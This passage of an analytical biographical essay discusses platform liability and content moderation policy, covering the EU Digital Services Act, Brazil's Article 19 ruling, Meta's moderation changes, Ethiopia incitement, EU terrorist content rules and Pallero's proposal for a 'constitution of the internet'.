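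The Act gives private complaints more weight than the guide does. A precise notice can give a host knowledge of illegal content if a careful host could tell it was illegal without a detailed legal examination. This resembles the guide's test of manifest illegality but is not limited to types of content the law has defined as manifestly illegal. The Act also addresses one of the guide's criticisms of earlier EU law, which gave platforms no clear protection when they voluntarily looked for illegal content. Under the Act, a platform does not lose its exemption merely because it searches in good faith.

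The explanatory recitals in the Council of the European Union's text (2022) also apply the ban on general monitoring to codes of conduct and crisis protocols. They describe the codes as voluntary, but if a very large platform is invited to join one and refuses without a proper explanation, regulators may consider the refusal when deciding whether the platform has broken the law. This is close to the pressure that the guide criticised in co-regulation.

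Trusted flaggers are organisations whose reports of illegal content get priority. The guide would give this status only to independent bodies with relevant expertise, under criteria set by law. The DSA Human Rights Alliance's *Principles for a Human Rights-Centered Application of the Digital Services Act* (2026) warns that the duty to act swiftly on such reports can lead to rushed decisions, and asks authorities not to make police forces trusted flaggers. It also opposes requiring automated tools that amount to general monitoring. Access Now and CELE support the principles, though Pallero is not among the individual supporters.

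### Brazil's ruling on Article 19

Brazil has moved further from the guide. Article 19 of the Marco Civil, the country's internet law, generally made platforms liable for users' posts only if they disobeyed a specific court order. On 26 June 2025 the Supreme Court ruled eight to three that the article was partly unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to fundamental rights and democracy. The court revised the ruling's terms on 17 June 2026 but left its overall design intact, according to Baker McKenzie's *Brazil STF clarifies liability framework for application providers*.

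A platform can now be liable if it receives a private notice of a crime or other unlawful act and leaves the content up. The same applies to accounts reported as fake, so the victim in the Facebook case would no longer need a judge's order first. WILMap's *Supreme Court themes 533 and 987*, a Stanford summary of the final terms, notes an exception for platforms that show reasonable doubt about illegality after a diligent review. Liability for private messages and for offences against a person's honour, such as defamation, still requires a court order, so the official in the Rosario dispute would need one if it happened in Brazil.

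The court and the guide largely agree on defamation. But for most other content, the guide requires removal on private notice only when illegality is obvious, whereas the Brazilian rule expects removal unless the platform can show reasonable doubt. The Brazilian rule helps victims who can't wait for a court, but makes it riskier for a company to defend a user's post.

The court presumes that a platform is at fault for paid advertisements, boosted posts and artificial distribution, even if nobody has complained. The platform can rebut this by proving that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time. The platform also has a duty of care over a fixed list of serious offences, including terrorism, child sexual abuse, human trafficking, incitement to discrimination and certain attacks on democracy. A single illegal post does not make it liable under this duty, which covers only a systemic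 failure to take adequate measures.

Justice Dias Toffoli's consolidated text, *Proposta consolidada Ministro Dias Toffoli*, defines adequate measures as those that provide the highest level of safety the state of the art allows for that kind of service. A large platform could hardly meet this standard without scanning content automatically, so the duty conflicts with the guide's view that no law should even encourage proactive filtering. The duty also covers incitement, which is much harder to identify out of context than a known child abuse image.

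Under the same duty, a platform owes no compensation for removing a lawful post, even if a court later restores it, so deletion is the safer choice in doubtful cases. The 2026 terms let users ask a court to prevent the removal of their posts, but few ordinary users are likely to do so in time. Artigo 19 (2025), the Brazilian branch of the free-expression organisation, criticised the original ruling's duty of care as uncertain and its presumption of liability as problematic. The court later changed that presumption to a rebuttable presumption of fault, but kept the same definition of systemic failure.

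### Meta's changes since 2025

While Brazil was increasing platforms' duties, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was reducing its moderation in the United States. In January 2025 it announced that it would stop scanning most new posts for violations and rely more on users' reports, according to Platformer's *How Meta's take on Community Notes misses the mark*. It continued to scan for illegal content and the most serious violations. This division partly follows the guide's advice against using software for decisions that need much interpretation.

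Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had halved enforcement mistakes in the United States, while the prevalence of violating content had stayed low and largely unchanged in most problem areas. If these figures are right, much of the earlier scanning did little good. But they are Meta's own measurements, and an overall average can hide a sharp rise in abuse against a small group.

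Meta changed both its rules on acceptable speech and how it enforces them. EFF welcomed, in theory, less automated flagging and more staff for appeals, but condemned any policy change that enables hate towards vulnerable communities. Access Now's *Our rights are at stake* warned that moderation changes without human rights protections would fuel attacks on marginalised groups. The guide supports both concerns because it recommends that platforms reduce automated errors and protect vulnerable users when designing their policies. Relying on user reports also leaves more of the flagging to the people under attack.

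Platformer attributes Meta's retreat partly to fear of retribution from Donald Trump, who was about to return to the presidency. Pírková and Pallero had mainly worried about governments pressing companies to remove more speech. Their objection to informal pressure applies here too, but their liability scheme offers no protection against a government that wants a platform to moderate less.

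## Work as policy director and views after leaving Access Now

In 2020 Pallero's work expanded from Latin American laws to include the power of the largest platforms. Most of the texts on his Access Now profile from this period were written collectively, so his own views are clearest in a June 2020 quotation, a summary of a January 2021 panel and a December 2023 interview.

### Facebook's Oversight Board

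In May 2020 Facebook named the first 20 members of its Oversight Board, which would hear appeals against some of the company's decisions to remove posts. Access Now had taken part in the consultations and had commented on the plan in *Protecting free expression in the era of online content moderation* (2019). On 1 June 2020 it released a discussion paper, which is on Pallero's profile. The accompanying post, *What the Facebook Oversight Board means for human rights*, has no byline. It describes the Board as a long-awaited chance for independent appeal, but stresses that the Board's value would depend on how it fitted with regulation and Facebook's business model.

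The Board published its first five decisions in January 2021 and overturned Facebook's removal in four of them, according to Access Now. Facebook had seven days to restore the posts and 30 days to report what it had done about the Board's advice. Access Now's *Facebook Oversight Board Makes First Decisions, But System Remains Flawed* said this might be a promising start but complained that the Board had not considered how Facebook's collection of personal data helps harmful content spread.

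That was a fair criticism of the system but harsh on the Board, which was set up to judge particular posts and could only advise on wider policy. A later law review article, *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future*, compares it with international human rights tribunals and concludes that it could become a meaningful check on Meta, though it lists whitewashing among the risks. Better appeals would help users whose posts Facebook had wrongly removed, but would not change its advertising business.

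### Brazil's disinformation bill

Three weeks after the Oversight Board paper, Pallero criticised a Brazilian bill that he thought would make large platforms more powerful. A draft by Senator Angelo Coronel would have required people to supply a valid identity document and a mobile number to open a social media or messaging account. Messaging services would have had to make messages traceable, and those that broke the law could have faced nationwide suspension, the penalty Pallero had opposed in the WhatsApp cases.

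In a press release, Access Now quoted Pallero as saying that the bill would "end up entrenching the power of concentrated big tech platforms by statute" because it would force them to collect identity data and monitor users' conversations. He did not explain further how this would entrench them, but it would probably do so in two ways. Identity checks cost money, which large companies can afford more easily than small competitors, and the checks would give large companies more information about their users.

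The point about cost is the weaker of the two, because the bill the Senate approved covered only platforms with more than two million users, according to Verfassungsblog's *Undercutting Internet Governance in Brazil* (2020). A new competitor would not have paid for the checks until it passed that size. The point about data applies at any threshold. Supporters could answer that identity records would help investigators find the people behind anonymous falsehoods. But *Undercutting Internet Governance in Brazil* also criticizes the bill for doing little about those who finance disinformation, who need not post anything themselves.

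On 24 June 2020, Access Now and other groups complained in a joint letter, *Brazilian disinformation bill threatens freedom of expression and privacy online*, that senators were about to vote on a text that was still changing. EFF reported that a new draft dropped app blocking but kept the identification and surveillance rules. The Senate approved the bill on 30 June. According to Access Now's *No fake news, more rights*, Felipe Rigoni, a member of the lower house, then told Access Now and a Brazilian digital rights coalition that he was working to remove the identification and traceability rules.

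The lower house spent the next three years expanding the bill into broader legislation on platforms' duties. It called off a vote in May 2023, and in April 2024 its president, Arthur Lira, set the text aside and announced a working group to write another. The Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on Article 19 came before Congress had settled the matter.

### Incitement in Ethiopia

In Ethiopia, campaigners wanted Facebook to moderate more. Haacaaluu Hundeessa, an Oromo musician and activist, was shot dead in Addis Ababa on 29 June 2020. More than 160 people died in the unrest that followed, and the government shut down the internet. Access Now's *Open letter to Facebook on violence-inciting speech* (2020), dated 27 July, accused the company of failing to stop incitement on its services. The Africa Freedom of Expression Exchange said it had joined 35 other organisations in the appeal. The letter is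 on Pallero's profile, but it is not known whether he helped write it.

The signatories asked Facebook to offer its reporting tools fully in Afaan Oromo and Tigrinya, as it already did in Amharic and English. They wanted enough reviewers who knew Ethiopia's politics and history to cover all the languages spoken there. They also asked the company to keep the incitement it removed, since victims might need it as evidence, and to assess the human rights risks before entering any new market.

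Other demands were for Facebook to stop its recommendation systems and targeted advertising from amplifying incitement, and to consider temporary limits on mass sharing when violence was imminent. Such limits can slow a dangerous rumour without anyone having to judge each post, though they also slow warnings and news.

By 18 December, Facebook had replied to Access Now and a civil war had begun in the northern region of Tigray. Amnesty International (2023) found that Facebook became "awash" with incitement and hatred during the conflict, particularly against Tigrayans. According to Crisis Group, documents leaked by former employee Frances Haugen showed that the company's main system for detecting hate speech could not adequately detect harmful posts in Amharic or Oromo. In November 2021 the South African outlet *The Continent* reported that Facebook had about one moderator for every 64,000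 Ethiopians. Facebook later made changes, but Crisis Group could not establish how much they achieved. Global Witness's *Now is the time to kill* described a test in which the company was still extremely poor at detecting hate speech in Ethiopia's main language.

This evidence strongly supports the letter's claim that Facebook had too few people and tools for the languages concerned. It is much harder to say how many lives better moderation would have saved. The signatories acknowledged that most Ethiopians had no internet access and that the government had a key role in whether incitement led to violence.

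### Terrorist content in Europe

The Christchurch Call followed the killing of 51 people at two New Zealand mosques in March 2019. It commits governments and technology companies to act against terrorist content without compromising human rights or a free and open internet, as InternetNZ's *Christchurch Call outcome is a vital first step in addressing terrorism* noted. On 2 November 2020, members of its civil society Advisory Network asked EU governments and the European Commission to honour those commitments in their legislation. Access Now's *Christchurch Call* summarises the appeal in one sentence and lists no specific demands, and its only known connection with Pallero is his profile.

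The EU was then negotiating a regulation on terrorist content. A week later, 16 organisations sent the negotiators a more detailed letter, published by Statewatch (2020). They asked for changes that would fully respect free expression, starting with the definition of terrorist content. The EU adopted the regulation in April 2021 without a final vote of the full Parliament. Southey (2021) explained in *Statement on the passing of the EU regulation* that platforms must remove terrorist content within one hour of receiving an order.

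An hour leaves a small platform little time to question a mistaken order. The regulation also lets authorities require "specific measures" from platforms exposed to terrorist content. Access Now and five other groups challenged the French decree that applied the regulation, according to Digital Watch's *A coalition of organisations takes EU's terrorist content regulation to court*. Access Now reported that the groups argued these measures could include automatic upload filters and conflict with the EU's ban on general monitoring. Under the regulation's terms, no one is obliged to use automated tools, so the objection is strongest as a prediction about what companies will do under pressure. It is unclear how the French court ruled.

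The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights has since found that moderation of terrorist content can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. This is a particularly poor result because the Call was a response to a far-right attack on Muslims. But the finding covers the practices of both authorities and platforms, so the regulation may not be the only cause.

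### Trump's removal and the Argentine programme

Several platforms removed Donald Trump's accounts after his supporters stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Three weeks later, Pallero joined an online panel on what the removals meant for Latin America. *Deplatforming Trump*, a summary by the organiser, Inter-American Dialogue, paraphrases his remarks but does not record whether he thought the platforms were right to remove the accounts.

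Pallero argued that disputes over who owns and monitors the media are old, but that social media companies now have a larger part in limiting public debate. He said that human rights treaties do not bind companies in the same way they bind governments, but that companies can choose to build human rights into their terms of service. He also said that platforms should resist government requests for information that violate users' rights, though he acknowledged that complying with differing national rules is hard for them.

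Pallero added that the justice system is imperfect in many Latin American countries, which makes transparency more important. Imperfect courts are a problem for the guide he had written with Pírková, which leaves most decisions about illegal content to courts or independent public bodies. Publishing a bad court order lets people criticise it but does not restore the removed post. Two other panellists, Pedro Vaca and Mariana Valente, doubted that companies based in North America knew enough to intervene in the region's political disputes. Their concern resembles the complaint in the Ethiopian letter about reviewers without local knowledge.

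In May 2021 the Oversight Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Trump but objected that it had no fixed length. Facebook then set the suspension at two years. Access Now took a firmer position than any Pallero is recorded as taking at the panel, and titled its June statement "No place for Trump's hate and disinformation on its platforms". Twitter restored Trump's account in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company, and Meta followed in early 2023.

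The last item on Pallero's profile is an announcement of 19 October 2021 that Natalia Zuazo, an Argentine journalist who writes about technology and power, would direct a programme for Access Now on content moderation and the rights of platform users in Argentina. No account of the programme's aims, budget or results is known. According to ADC (2022), Access Now took part in Argentine panels on moderation and censorship in September 2022 with the ADC and the regional group Observacom. These panels may have been unrelated to Zuazo's programme.

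### The case for a "constitution of the internet"

By December 2023, when DW Akademie interviewed him as CELE's advocacy coordinator, Pallero had little faith in voluntary commitments. He said the public could not depend on "the goodwill of one powerful individual" at the head of a company. He did not name anyone, though Musk is an obvious candidate. There are no known later statements of his views, and no known statements from him on artificial intelligence.

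Pallero's argument starts with the internet's protocols, the shared technical rules that separate networks use to exchange data. These rules let someone in Córdoba open a website hosted in Nairobi even though different companies run the networks in between. He wanted to protect the protocols first because without them people could not all reach one another.

Pallero saw governments as one threat to a unified internet. He said that some countries can partly or completely isolate themselves, and that the internet in China already differs from the one in Iran. He also objected to new protocols proposed at the ITU, which he thought would make it easier for states to cut off parts of the internet or control content. He probably had in mind "New IP", which Huawei and Chinese partners presented there in 2019. Laws can divide the internet too, and he pointed out that copyright makes it vary even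 among Western countries.

The other threat was unequal power. Western companies own the cables, platforms and applications, and Pallero argued that people who see this as unjust will turn against the whole system, allowing China and Russia to present their model as an alternative. He therefore did not regard every restriction as authoritarian. He found Brazil's platform bill "problematic in some respects", but saw it as a democracy's response to the excessive power of American platforms.

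He therefore proposed that governments agree on a minimum set of rules that let anyone talk to anyone, "something like a constitution of the internet". He also wanted the law to require platforms to interoperate, so that their users could exchange messages and data with users of other services, and he wanted stronger antitrust law to prevent one or two companies from dominating. He did not think the EU's Digital Services Act was enough, because it would make powerful companies more accountable without reducing their power.

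The least supported part of this argument is the claim that Western dominance makes the Chinese or Russian model more appealing. Brazil shows that a democracy may regulate platforms because it resents their power, without adopting Chinese-style controls. China began building its filtering system before Facebook existed. Pallero could defend the more modest claim that Western dominance gives governments a popular excuse for control, and that reducing that dominance would make the excuse less convincing. Even then, his proposals would mainly change the platforms, and the same companies would still own the cables.

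Pallero gave the example of Threads, Meta's competitor to X, which he said had not launched in Europe because it did not conform to EU data protection law. Meta had given a vaguer reason, uncertainty about coming EU rules, and launched Threads there on 14 December 2023, nine days after the interview appeared. European law may have delayed the launch by five months, but it did not create a lasting division. In the same week as the launch, Meta began testing a way for people on Mastodon, an independent social network, to see some Threads posts. The test showed that large platforms can interoperate, though Meta was free to end it.

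### The costs of required interoperability

Protecting the internet's protocols does not by itself make platforms interoperate. The protocols already let a phone connect to both WhatsApp and Telegram, but a WhatsApp user cannot send a message to someone who has only Telegram. People stay with a service because their friends use it, even if they dislike its owner. The best argument for Pallero's proposal is that requiring platforms to interoperate would let people leave without losing touch with their friends.

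It would also create security and privacy risks. Two services can keep a conversation encrypted from end to end only if their systems are compatible. The second company would also learn something about who is contacting whom, and a spammer banned from one service could return through another with weaker checks. Facebook took a similar risk when it let outside apps collect data about users' friends, and the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data gathered this way.

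Pallero did not discuss these risks in the interview, but he could reply that the law can limit what companies share. The EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest messaging services to open basic functions to competitors that ask. The services must preserve their existing level of security, including end-to-end encryption, and users can decline to take part. These rules address encryption well but privacy only partly, because a company cannot deliver a message without knowing where to send it. This loss of privacy is easier to accept for private messages, where the sender chooses the recipient, than for social networks, where one person's photographs and contacts reveal a lot about other people.

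Interoperability also would not necessarily spread power. Email has worked across competing services for decades, yet Google and Microsoft handle a large share of it. Pallero's call for antitrust law partly addresses this objection, but he did not say which companies he would break up or which mergers he would forbid.

### Who would write and enforce it

Pallero did not say who should draft his constitution. If all governments did, the states he distrusted would help write it. In the case of the UN cybercrime treaty, which he cited as a threat, negotiation removed some of the dangers he feared but not all of them. Russia started the process, and the General Assembly adopted the convention in December 2024. It opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The final text includes a human rights clause and leaves out many of the offences Russia had wanted. But it also provides for countries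 to help one another collect electronic evidence of any crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Digital rights groups objected that some governments punish peaceful criticism that severely.

The engineers who write internet standards would be more likely to protect the common protocols, but they can't force anyone to use them. They also have no power over a government that orders a shutdown, as Ethiopia's did in 2020.

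A smaller group of democracies could instead agree on the rules and enforce them in their own courts. This would work best against companies, which want access to those countries' markets. It would do much less for people in Iran or Russia, whose governments are the most likely to isolate them. Pallero compared his minimum rules to basic human rights agreements. Such agreements seldom stop a determined government, but they give its critics a standard to cite in court and abroad, and his rules might achieve about as much in Iran or Russia.
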